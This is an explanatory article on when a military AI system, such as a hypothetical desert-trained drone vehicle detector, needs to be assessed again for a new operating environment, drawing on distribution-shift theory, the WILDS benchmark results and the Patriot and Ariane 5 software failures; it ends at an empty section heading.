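# Fitness for purpose and new operating environments: when an AI system must be assessed again

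## What does it mean for an AI system to be fit for purpose?

A system is fit for purpose if it is adequate for a stated task, with stated users and under stated conditions. The idea also applies to pumps and bridges, but it is particularly hard to apply to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from examples. Developers train such a system to tell a tank from a lorry by giving it labelled images instead of writing rules. A training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, so its later behaviour depends on what those images contained. According to the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, AI models commonly depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate.

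The claim that an AI system works can be checked only if it specifies a task, a user and a set of conditions. A program may find armoured vehicles well enough to help an analyst sort last month's footage but be far too unreliable to pick what a missile hits. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, in the ethics and law of military AI, examining a system alone rarely settles whether its use is permissible, and the context and limits of use usually matter more.

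Armed forces use test and evaluation to decide whether a system is good enough to field. They measure its performance and judge the result. A good result gives assurance, which is evidence-based confidence that the system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Intended use means the task, users and conditions the system was designed and approved for. If the operating environment changes, that confidence may no longer be justified. The force must then decide whether to assess the system again, which can mean new testing, a new weapons review (a state's legal check on whether it could use a weapon lawfully), or both.

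### A drone over the desert

Suppose an army buys a small reconnaissance drone with a camera and a detector. The detector is an image-recognition model that draws a box around anything it classes as an armoured vehicle and sends the picture to a crew on the ground. The army tests the drone in daylight and clear air, against tanks and personnel carriers on bare desert sand. The detector finds 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles and raises a false alarm on 1 in every 100 images that contain none. The army approves the drone. A year later, a commander wants to fly it, with the same software, over a wooded region where people live, farm and drive to work.

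*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a vision system trained mostly on desert terrain, which may struggle in jungle. The paper offers this as an illustration and reports no trial. It criticises the Technology Readiness Level, a scale from 1 to 9 on which defence agencies rate the maturity of a technology. A model can reach level 7, a prototype shown in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The rating records that the model was demonstrated in a realistic environment, but not how closely that environment resembles the next one.

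### Parker's account of adequacy for purpose

In 2020, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker worked out what "adequate for a purpose" could mean for scientific models, such as the computer simulations that forecasters use to predict storm surges. As Parker notes in *Model Evaluation* (2024), evaluators may equate a model's quality with accurate and comprehensive representation of the world, with similarity in relevant respects, or with fitness for purpose. Evaluators who care only about representation compare the model with its target, while those who care about fitness also have to look at the people and setting involved.

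Parker's main definition concerns reliability in a type of use. A tool *M* is adequate for purpose *P* in a context of use *C* if and only if people who use *M* in *C*-type situations are very likely to achieve *P*. In shorthand:

Pr(users achieve *P* | they use *M* in *C*) ≥ *t*

where *t* is whatever probability the evaluator takes "very likely" to mean. Parker separates this from adequacy in a single instance, which requires only that the tool did the job that time. If the drone spots one tank through a gap in the trees, it was adequate on that occasion. A commander planning a month of flights needs the stronger property.

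The context *C* consists of the users, their method of working and the background circumstances. Together with the purpose and the target (the thing in the world that the model represents), these make up what Parker calls a problem space, and the model has to suit all of it jointly. A model can therefore fail because it is poorly matched to its users or circumstances. A physical model may be so sensitive that vibration in the building spoils it. A very accurate set of equations may explain nothing to a reader who cannot work out the explanation from them. A simulation may contain a simplification that amplifies the errors its users commonly make in the starting data, though it might serve well with better data.

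Fitness, unlike adequacy, comes in degrees. When a purpose allows degrees of success, an evaluator can rank the possible outcomes from barely acceptable to the best hoped for. A tool is fitter if it reliably reaches a higher rank. A drone that reliably finds half the vehicles in a wood has some fitness for reconnaissance there, though perhaps less than the commander requires.

Parker wrote about scientific models, whereas a drone is equipment that acts on people's decisions. Her account still extends easily to drones, since her definitions refer to tools and she allows for practical purposes as well as scientific ones. It also explains why one accuracy figure cannot establish that a system is fit for purpose. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) gives a reason that also applies here: a user who, in a new context, wants to avoid false positives more than false negatives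 needs to know how the developers traded one against the other. A false alarm over empty desert only makes the drone's crew glance at a picture of a rock, but over farmland it may direct fire at a tractor with a driver in it. Even if the detector's error rates stayed exactly the same as in the desert, which nobody has reason to expect, it could be fit for use over desert and unfit for use over farmland.

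On this account, tests of fitness can also be divided into direct and indirect ones. A direct test samples the type of use in question, and its strength depends on the size of the sample and whether it is random or unusually easy. An indirect test samples some other type of use and needs an argument to connect the two. Parker's example is a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor. Testing it directly would require a breach, so scientists check the model against other releases in other places. Good results may give only weak support if those places have simple topography and the land around the reactor is complex. Similarly, the desert trial is a direct test of the drone for desert use and an indirect test for use in the woods.

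One objection to this view is that an evaluator who must consider target, users, method, circumstances and purpose together will often be unable to tell whether the tool is adequate. Parker accepts this and suggests looking for an easier purpose that is still worthwhile. For the drone, that might mean picking out images an analyst should look at first, instead of locating the armoured vehicles in a particular valley. Assessing the drone against the easier purpose is honest only if the crew really does use the output that way.

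A tool can be judged "inadequate in this context" even if the tool itself is not what needs repair. If a detector performs poorly because its crew is badly trained, the army could retrain the crew and leave the detector unchanged. This answers another complaint, that holding this view means blaming a good tool for other people's failures.

A harder objection to Parker's account concerns data. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extend the account from models to data, arguing that people should also judge data by their fitness for particular purposes. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool of evaluation when one group generates the data and another uses them. Military procurement often has that structure.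 A contractor may collect and label desert images years before any commander considers using the system in woodland, so nobody can judge the images for that purpose when they are collected. The objection does not defeat Parker's account, at least for fielded systems, but it does mean that a judgement of fitness made when the data were new has to be made again by someone who knows the new purpose and can still find out what the data contain.

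### What different tests can show

The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines verification as checking whether a system meets its written specification, and validation as checking whether it meets the user's actual need in the most realistic environment that testers can achieve. Suppose the drone's specification requires it to find 90 of every 100 armoured vehicles in daylight. If it finds 95, it passes verification, and that result stands wherever the army sends it, because the specification includes no requirement about trees. Only validation tests whether the specification set the right requirements.

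Machine-learning developers use "validation" differently. They check learning and tune settings using "validation data", which are examples drawn from the same population as the training data. If a contractor reports that a detector trained on desert pictures "performed well in validation", this may mean only that it did well on more desert pictures.

The military also tests systems in stages. Developmental testing runs alongside design and checks components, integration and technical performance against the contract. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in its planned operating environment. In the traditional air force sequence described in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a system that fails developmental testing returns to the designers, and one that passes moves to operational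 testing. A system that fails operational testing goes back a stage. The report concluded that this clear division does not work for AI, which developers have to keep retraining and retesting as conditions change.

Developmental testing can show how accurate the detector is on given images and why it misses some, but not that a brigade will find the enemy column in time. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI evaluations, notes that a way of measuring may suit one purpose and be inadequate for another.

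Operational testing comes closer to Parker's direct test. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), testers must evaluate a system representative of the one that units will receive, with trained operators, in operationally relevant conditions. The definition of "operationally relevant" covers terrain, vegetation (including trees), climate and opposing forces, but only as the unit can expect to meet them in real operations. If the planners expected desert, a desert test satisfied the rule. However good the plan, the National Academies committee considered it certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their original training data.

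Outsiders may soon find it harder to learn what a test covered. In August 2026 the Pentagon ended its public weapons testing reports and cut its independent testing office (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The department said the cuts would save money, but critics warned of costly mistakes.

### The parts of an operating environment

An operating environment is everything outside a system that affects how well it works. Changes in terrain or weather are easy to see, but other parts of the environment can change while the landscape stays the same. For the drone, moving from desert to woodland could change all of these at once.

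| Part of the environment | Desert test | Wooded, populated region |
|---|---|---|
| Physical conditions | Bare ground, clear air, strong light | Tree cover, shade, rain, seasonal leaves |
| Sensors' view | Whole vehicles against plain sand | Pieces of vehicles between branches |
| Objects and people present | Military vehicles and test staff | Tractors, buses, timber lorries, residents |
| Adversary | Vehicles parked in the open | Crews with nets, decoys and jammers |
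| Mission | Find vehicles on a range | Warn patrols, or propose targets near homes |
| Operators | A test crew who know the drone well | Recently trained soldiers on a night shift |
| Connected systems | Steady radio link and satellite positioning | Broken links, traffic from other units' drones |

The mission belongs in the table because soldiers use equipment in ways its designers never planned. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to destroy static targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out techniques for doing so with the same bomb. An autonomous system has no operator in continuous control who can adapt in this way, so testers are largely responsible for showing that the new use works. The guidebook also describes a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and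 has to fly where an enemy denies it the signal, and a ground vehicle designed for well-marked American roads that a force then needs in the United Kingdom, where traffic drives on the left.

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Ten factors with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, and twelve such factors make a trillion. The guidebook's estimate for an autonomous system is billions to trillions of possible conditions and scenarios.

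### When is an environment new?

No two drone flights take place in identical conditions, since the light, the dust and the person watching the screen can all change. If every difference made an environment new, no test would support any later use, but if none did, one successful week in the desert would justify using the drone anywhere. An environment should therefore count as new only when it differs in a way that matters. On Parker's definition, a difference matters when it pushes the chance of achieving the purpose below the threshold. For a weapon, the purpose has to include avoiding certain harms as well as finding certain targets.

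That defines the word but does not make it easy to apply. The direct way to learn whether woodland pushes the drone below the threshold is to test it there, which is the expense the commander hoped to avoid. Describing the context more narrowly or more broadly does not help. If the context is "daylight flights over this desert range", the trial supports the claim well, but the claim covers very little. A broader context such as "reconnaissance flights" includes the woods, but the trial tested only a small part of it.

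People resort to reasoning about whether a difference will matter, but that reasoning is unreliable for learned systems. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle whose vision model triggers a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. The desert drone might likewise rely on a vehicle's hard shadow on sand, or on the tracks behind it. If so, an overcast day in the same desert could matter more than a change of continent. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference in statistical pattern between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, but the term does not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

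Deciding which differences matter requires knowledge that is divided among developers, commanders and testers. Developers know which images went into training, and their choices also affect the assessment. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, finds that accuracy assessments under the Act depend on how developers define the intended purpose, how they collect and split the data, and which candidate models they select. Developers can list the approved conditions in an operational design domain, but they can include only conditions they thought of. The commander knows the valley, its farms and the enemy's habits, but has probably never seen the training images. Testers know what happened on the range. The commander's staff can see that there are trees, but whether the trees matter depends on how the detector finds a tank, which even the developers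 may not know.

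## Why can a good test result fail to hold in a different environment?

A test score is an average over the conditions that testers included. With the drone's desert error rates, and a vehicle in half the trial images, the detector was right on 97% of them. Suppose the army repeats the trial with some other landscapes added. The detector is again right on 97% of desert images, but on only 80% of forest images and 70% of images of towns. If 80% of the images show desert, 15% forest and 5% towns, the overall score is:

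0.80 × 97% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.05 × 70% = 93.1%

The commander's region is 10% open desert, 30% forest and 60% towns. If the detector does exactly as well on each landscape as it did in the trial, its score there will be:

0.10 × 97% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.60 × 70% = 75.7%

The software and its accuracy on each landscape are the same in both calculations. The score falls by 17 points because the trial gave most weight to the landscape where the detector does best. A commander could have predicted the fall from the three separate accuracy figures and a map of the new area, but not from the 93.1% alone.

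Neither commander could work out how well the detector would perform in snow, because the trial contained no snow images. If a fifth of the images showed snow and the rest kept the same proportions, the overall score could be anything from 60.6%, if the detector got every snow image wrong, to 80.6%, if it got them all right. Narrowing that range requires evidence from outside the trial.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

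Statisticians describe an environment by how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs in it. Write *x* for the input, here an image, and *y* for the correct answer, here "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The joint probability of the two splits in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the image, and P(x | y) is the probability of an image given the answer. With an asterisk for the new environment, the three main kinds of shift are:

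| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Drone example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P*(x) ≠ P(x) | P*(y \| x) = P(y \| x) | More images show shade and branches |
| Label shift | P*(y) ≠ P(y) | P*(x \| y) = P(x \| y) | Armoured vehicles look the same but are much rarer |
| Concept shift | P*(y \| x) ≠ P(y \| x) | Possibly P(x) | The enemy sets out inflatable tanks, so a picture that used to mean "tank" often means "decoy" |

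Covariate shift lowers the detector's score only if a larger share of the new images are ones it handles badly. In *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) call a feature a "prediction error modifier" if a model's error varies with it. Terrain is one such feature for the drone's detector. If the detector does equally well on every day of the week, the day is not a modifier, and the army can ignore it. Testers can therefore measure which differences matter, but only for features that varied in the test. If the crew took every desert picture at noon, the army cannot tell from the results whether long shadows cause mistakes.

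Label shift also changes P(y | x), since a blurred shape is less likely to be a tank where tanks are rare. Engineers usually use the term concept shift only for changes that rarity alone does not explain, such as the decoys. Concept shift is the hardest of the three to handle without going to the new environment. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) leaves it out because handling it requires labelled examples from both environments. A real move will often combine all three shifts. The woods hide parts of vehicles, contain fewer vehicles and may conceal decoys.

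### When an old result can be reweighted for a new place

The 75.7% came from old results and new proportions. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such a calculation is legitimate. Their subject was medical and social experiments. In one of their examples, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can take the Los Angeles result for each age and average those results using New York's ages. For the drone, which runs the same detector on every image, their transport formula reduces to:

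P*(y) = Σ_z P(y | z) P*(z)

Here *y*, the outcome to predict, is a correct answer from the detector, and *z* is the terrain. P(y | z) comes from the trial, and P*(z) comes from a map of the new region.

The formula holds only if *z* accounts for every difference between the two places that affects the outcome. Suppose the forest in the trial was a pine plantation with wide gaps between the rows, and the commander's forest is oak in full leaf. The 80% does not carry over, even though both places are labeled "forest". The testers could split forest into finer categories by species, season and density of leaf. Each split makes it more plausible that results within a category will match, but leaves fewer test images in each category and makes it more likely that some category has none.

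A proxy can also suggest that a result needs adjusting when it doesn't. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded language skill, which has no influence on the treatment's effect but is associated with age, which does. The result needs adjusting if New Yorkers have different language skills because they are older, but not if they are the same age and learn the language sooner. The recorded data can look identical in both cases. Similarly, if a map agency counts scrubland as forest, the drone's new region may have more forest on paper than the trial area did, though the drone will see no more trees. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion", which means that analysts have to know why two places differ as well as by how much.

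In another of their examples, the treatment itself changes *z*, so the weights have to describe the new place with the treatment in use. The same problem can arise with military drones. A map shows the terrain, but the images that matter depend on where the enemy parks. Once crews learn that drones are overhead, they may move their vehicles out of the open and into villages. The proportions that the army measured before the first flight would then be wrong, because the flights changed where the crews park.

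Steingrimsson and colleagues state the conditions for prediction models such as the detector. The relationship between inputs and correct answers must be the same in both places, and every kind of input that occurs in the new place must have some chance of occurring in the old data. They call the second condition positivity, and snow violates it. Their method gives each old test case a weight equal to the odds that a case like it comes from the new place instead of the old one. It needs a sample of inputs from the new place but no correct answers for them. For the drone, each desert image gets a weight of 10/80, or one eighth, each forest image 2 and each town image 12. Calculating a weight for snow images would require dividing by zero, because they had no chance of occurring in the old data.

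Large weights make an estimate less precise even where positivity holds. If the broader trial used 1,000 images, only 50 showed towns, and those 50 now carry 60% of the weight. The margin of error grows from about 1.5 percentage points either way on the original 93.1% to about 8 points on the reweighted 75.7%.

Pearl and Bareinboim also remark that researchers would rather list threats to generalisation than state the assumptions that would permit it, because a stated assumption invites criticism. A warning in a test report that "performance may vary in other environments" is safe to write but of little use to a commander. The report is more useful if it claims that accuracy measured in forest will carry over because canopy density is similar, since the commander's staff can check that claim.

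### Rare targets and false alarms

Label shift can make a detector's alarms nearly worthless while its error rates stay the same. Suppose that over the new region the detector still finds 95% of armoured vehicles and raises false alarms on 2% of images without one, twice the desert rate. What an alarm is worth then depends on the base rate *r*, the share of images that contain a vehicle:

P(vehicle | alarm) = 0.95r / (0.95r + 0.02(1 − r))

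For 10,000 images, the results are:

| | One image in 5 has a vehicle | One image in 500 has a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a vehicle | 2,000 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 1,900 | 19 |
| False alarms | 160 | About 200 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 92% | 9% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.4% | 98.0% |

When vehicles are rare, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. Overall accuracy still rises slightly, because most images are now empty and the detector is more accurate on empty images than on images with vehicles. Someone who looked only at accuracy would think the drone had improved. At one vehicle in 500 images, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.8% accurate.

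Test ranges tend to have high base rates because testing at a low base rate takes many more images. To show the detector 100 vehicles at one per 500 images, the army would have to collect and label 50,000, so it parks vehicles where the drone will fly. This is a sensible way to measure how many vehicles the detector finds, but the share of alarms that are correct applies only to the range.

For alarms to be right 92% of the time at the lower base rate, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 6,200. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, they would have to test the system on almost 19,000 independent images of empty ground without a single false alarm. Successive video frames of the same field are not independent, so the footage would have to come from many places.

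The army also has to find out the new base rate. *Quantification in-the-wild* (2015), which tests ways of estimating how common each class is in new data, describes the problem as intractable if the shift is arbitrary and none of the new data is labelled. Analysts can either assume that only the base rate has changed or label a small random sample.

### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

A drone can photograph a new region in an afternoon, but someone still has to find out which shapes in the pictures were tanks. It would save a great deal of work if the pictures alone could show whether the detector will cope. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on how badly a model can do after a move. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of images grows, the bound is:

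ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The model is *h*, the source environment where it learned is *S*, and the target environment where the army will use it is *T*. Its error rate is ε_S in the source environment and ε_T in the target environment.

The term *d* measures how different the two environments are for the family of models from which the developers chose *h*. Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of images from *S* and some fraction of images from *T*, and *d* is twice the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs of models. Developers can approximate this kind of distance by training a classifier to identify which environment an image came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, the environments are similar for that family. This method requires images from both environments but no record of which ones contain tanks.

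The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on *S* and *T* that any single model in the family could achieve. Suppose the detector's desert error is 3%, half of *d* is 10 percentage points and λ is 2 points. Its error in the woods is then at most 15%. But λ includes the best model's error in the woods, which nobody can calculate without labels from the woods. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, using the example of spam filters, where users receive different emails but mostly agree on what counts as spam. The assumption is much riskier when an enemy uses inflatable decoys, because if the same picture shows a real tank in one place and a decoy in the other, no model that sees only the picture can be right in both.

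The bound can also be too loose to use. Modern image models can tell sand from trees almost perfectly, and for a family of models that flexible, *d* can reach its maximum of 2. The bound then allows an error of 100% or more, so it rules nothing out. The detector may still work, because the trees may make every image look different while leaving the vehicles easy to find. The theorem's main use for a tester is to show what can and cannot be learned from new pictures.

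Later work shows that a better formula would not remove the gap. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy in a new environment from unlabelled data without assumptions about how the environments differ. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a simple case in which two environments differ only in the correct answers, so no amount of labelled data from the old environment and unlabelled data from the new one is enough to identify the right feature to use.

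In the drone example, the estimated share of correct alarms depends heavily on the assumption used. Suppose the drone flies over the new region for a week and raises an alarm on 2% of images. In the desert trial, with vehicles in half the images, 99% of alarms were right. One analyst assumes that an alarm means the same as it did in the desert, and concludes that 99% of the new alarms are right too. Another assumes that the detector's desert error rates still hold and that vehicles have become rarer. If so, about 1.1% of the images contain a vehicle, and only 51% of the alarms are right. Both assumptions fit the alarm rate equally well, so somebody has to check some of the alarms to find out which is closer to the truth.

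Analysts can check the detector with a modest sample. If they label 400 randomly chosen images from the new region and the detector is right on 76% of them, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. This is a direct test in Parker's sense. It doesn't require a theory of how the two places differ, but it covers only the conditions in which the drone took those images.

### How large the losses were in WILDS

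Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured these losses on real data in *WILDS*. They worked with specialists in several fields to assemble ten datasets in which each example was labelled with its source, such as a camera, hospital or region. They then trained standard models and compared their performance on data from familiar and unfamiliar sources.

In one dataset, models must find the heads of wheat plants, with training photographs from Europe and test photographs from North America. Dense wheat is harder to pick out, so a low score might reflect harder fields in North America rather than the change of location. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained a second model on a mixture of both kinds of field and tested it on the same sort of North American images. They lacked the data to do this for the animal, tumour and code datasets below, so they tested on new examples from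 the same sources as the training data instead.

| Task | What was new | Measure | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name animals in photographs from automatic cameras | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Find wheat heads | Regions | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
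| Complete computer code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Macro F1 combines missed animals and wrong names into one score for each species, then averages the scores so that rare species count as much as common ones.

Such losses may occur when a model relies on the background in its images. A fixed animal camera photographs the same background thousands of times, and a model can learn to associate that background with the species that usually walk past the camera. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes earlier work in which, for this reason, tests on new images from the same cameras greatly overstated accuracy at new locations.

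Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed by other researchers to cope with shift. All three lowered the score for tumours at the new hospital. The clear gains came on a dataset of online comments, where the best method raised accuracy on the worst-served demographic group from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the 92.2% average across all comments. In the satellite data, differences between regions appeared only when the images also came from later years, so testing each change separately would have missed the problem.

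These results don't show how often a new environment causes harm, because the researchers picked datasets that showed large drops. They also describe real shifts that caused no large drop, including in object recognition for driving in new locations. In data on New York police stops, predictions were much worse for some districts and racial groups, but training models specifically on those groups did not help. The researchers suspected that the cause was noisier records rather than a shift. A poor result in a new place may mean that accurate predictions are harder to make there, and more local training data will not necessarily fix that.

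### Whether large pretrained models have closed the gap

Most image developers now start from a large model already trained on a huge general collection, then fine-tune it, which means adjusting it to their task with a smaller set of labelled examples. One such model is CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), the best fine-tuned version of CLIP scored 49.6 on familiar animal cameras and 38.1 on new ones. The original WILDS model scored 47.0 and 31.0, so the gap narrowed from 16 points to 11.5. On satellite images from later years, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 42.8%. Without fine-tuning, CLIP scored only 8.7 on familiar cameras and 11.0 on new ones, so a small gap does not by itself show that a model performs well.

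The size of the remaining loss depends on how testers average the results. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that the plain accuracy of another fine-tuned CLIP model on the same animal dataset fell from 81.1% on familiar cameras to 78.3% on new ones, while its macro F1 fell from 51.7 to 39.3. Common species dominate plain accuracy because it counts every photograph equally. Macro F1 gives each species equal weight, so it better reveals poor performance on rare species, which military targets are more likely to resemble.

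*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports the most encouraging recent result, which also comes from wildlife. Its system identifies African animals in two steps. A general detector finds the animal, then a classifier built on DINOv3, a large pretrained image model from Meta, names the species. The developers fine-tuned the classifier on 52,292 images and tested the system on three collections that supplied none of them. It named the species correctly in 91.3% of images from the Namibian desert, 89.4% from the Kenyan savanna and 89.7% from Malawian woodland. Two single-step detectors trained on the same regional images were correct on about 55% of images overall, mainly because they found no animal in about a quarter of them.

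This is close to what the commander would like to see, with little difference between desert and woodland in places absent from the fine-tuning data. The result calls for caution, though, because the group that built the system also ran the comparison, and the system benefited from the earlier training of both its parts as well as from its design. The developers scored familiar sources with a different measure, so the exact drop in performance is unknown. Seven of the system's 33 kinds of animal did not occur in the new collections, so they were untested there, like snow in the drone trial. A fourth model, SpeciesNet, had learned from more than 65 million images but scored only 53%, largely because it often gave a cautious answer such as "mammal", which the researchers counted as wrong. When it named a species, it was right 93.6% of the time. The answer "mammal" might help someone sorting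 photographs, but it is no use to a ranger who wants an alert for rhinoceroses.

Other fields have had less success. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications* (2026) tested three models pretrained on large collections of satellite data, and all three did sharply worse in a farming region they had not seen. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large models for tissue slides and found that all ten strongly encoded which hospital a slide came from, through traces such as staining. When the models got the cancer type wrong, they tended to have confused the slide with others from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later study of 20 such models in which none was fully robust, although those with more training data tended to do better.

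More training data could help in two ways. A model might learn general features that work anywhere, or its training data might already contain the supposedly new conditions. Only the first would help in an environment whose conditions are missing from the data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tried to separate the two by training CLIP models on a web collection with drawings, sketches and other non-photographic images removed. The resulting models lacked much of CLIP's usual strength on such images. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) similarly found that varied training data helps a model with unseen styles, but that the model still does worse than one that has seen similar examples.

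There is also evidence that models can generalise to unfamiliar conditions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued that older robustness tests had become too easy because the web images used to train models already include plenty of blur and compression damage. They designed six distortions that should be unfamiliar even to models trained on such images, and the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. However, the test used distorted images of ordinary objects, and the correct answers stayed the same. It did not include rarer targets or decoys.

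For the drone, a pretrained model would probably lose less accuracy between desert and woodland than one trained only on desert images. How much less depends partly on whether its training data included anything like a half-hidden armoured vehicle seen from above. Web collections contain many photographs of trees and tanks, but perhaps few images of camouflaged tanks taken with a military thermal camera. An army that buys a detector built on someone else's pretrained model may be unable to find out what the training data contained, in which case it cannot use that data to judge whether the woodland is new to the detector.

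## What has happened when tested systems met conditions they were not tested for?

The best-documented failures of tested systems in untested conditions come from software with hand-written rules. In two of these cases, investigators traced the failure to a single arithmetic step that went wrong under a condition nobody had tested. Failures of learned models are much less well documented, and the evidence on Western drones in Ukraine consists mostly of leaks, press interviews and the manufacturers' replies.

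### Old software in a new setting

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of Patriot missiles guarding the air base there was running but did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office (GAO) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

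After a Patriot radar detected an object, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then searched only a zone around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer treated it as a confirmed Scud. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert that count into a decimal number, which its 24-bit registers (the small stores that hold numbers during arithmetic) could not hold exactly. GAO's figures imply a loss of about a ten-millionth of a second per tick, which added up for as long as the system ran.

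| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot system could not track a Scud once its range gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours of continuous operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Patriot's designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about Mach 2, and expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, crews mostly stayed in permanent positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5. The shift in the range gate is proportional to both running time and target speed, so on GAO's figures, four hours of running against a Mach 2 target would have moved the gate only about 11 metres. A test that accurately reproduced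 the European mission could easily have missed the fault.

The Army knew that much of this was new. It had never used the Patriot against Scuds, and its engineers modified the software six times during the conflict. They did not treat running time as a change, because they assumed that crews were not running the system continuously for eight hours or more. They had little data to correct that assumption, because American commanders had decided against attaching data recorders, which they feared might shut the system down.

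Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February their data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. The engineers released a correction five days later, but never used the data to work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. GAO's findings explain why the battery did not fire, but they do not establish whether a Patriot missile would have stopped that Scud.

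On 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its maiden flight because of software that had caused no such failure on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The rocket's two identical inertial reference units, which sensed its movements and calculated which way it was pointing, had almost the same design as those on Ariane 4. One routine in the units aligned their sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Engineers kept this feature on Ariane 5, although it had no use there.

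According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value in the alignment routine that depended on this speed grew too large for a 16-bit whole number, whose maximum is 32,767. The conversion failed and the navigation unit shut down, as its specification required. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a backup unit can cover, but the backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

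Engineers had considered this type of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four. To limit the computer's workload, they left the other three unprotected, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For horizontal speed, this was correct on Ariane 4's flight path but not on Ariane 5's.

The project ran extensive tests, but none put the real unit through Ariane 5's flight path. The partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the unit could pass verification without being tested for it or validated for Ariane 5. Engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of complete flights, but in 1992 they decided to use a software model instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted their arguments as technically valid but saw "a definite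 risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. After the accident, a simulation with the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

The partners treated Ariane 5's inertial unit as an old component, although the new rocket was part of the unit's operating environment. The board presumed that the partners had kept the alignment routine because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well. Leaving such software alone is often sensible, since changes can introduce faults, but it offers no protection when the operating environment changes. The board recommended that engineers identify the hidden assumptions in all flight software and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

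### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

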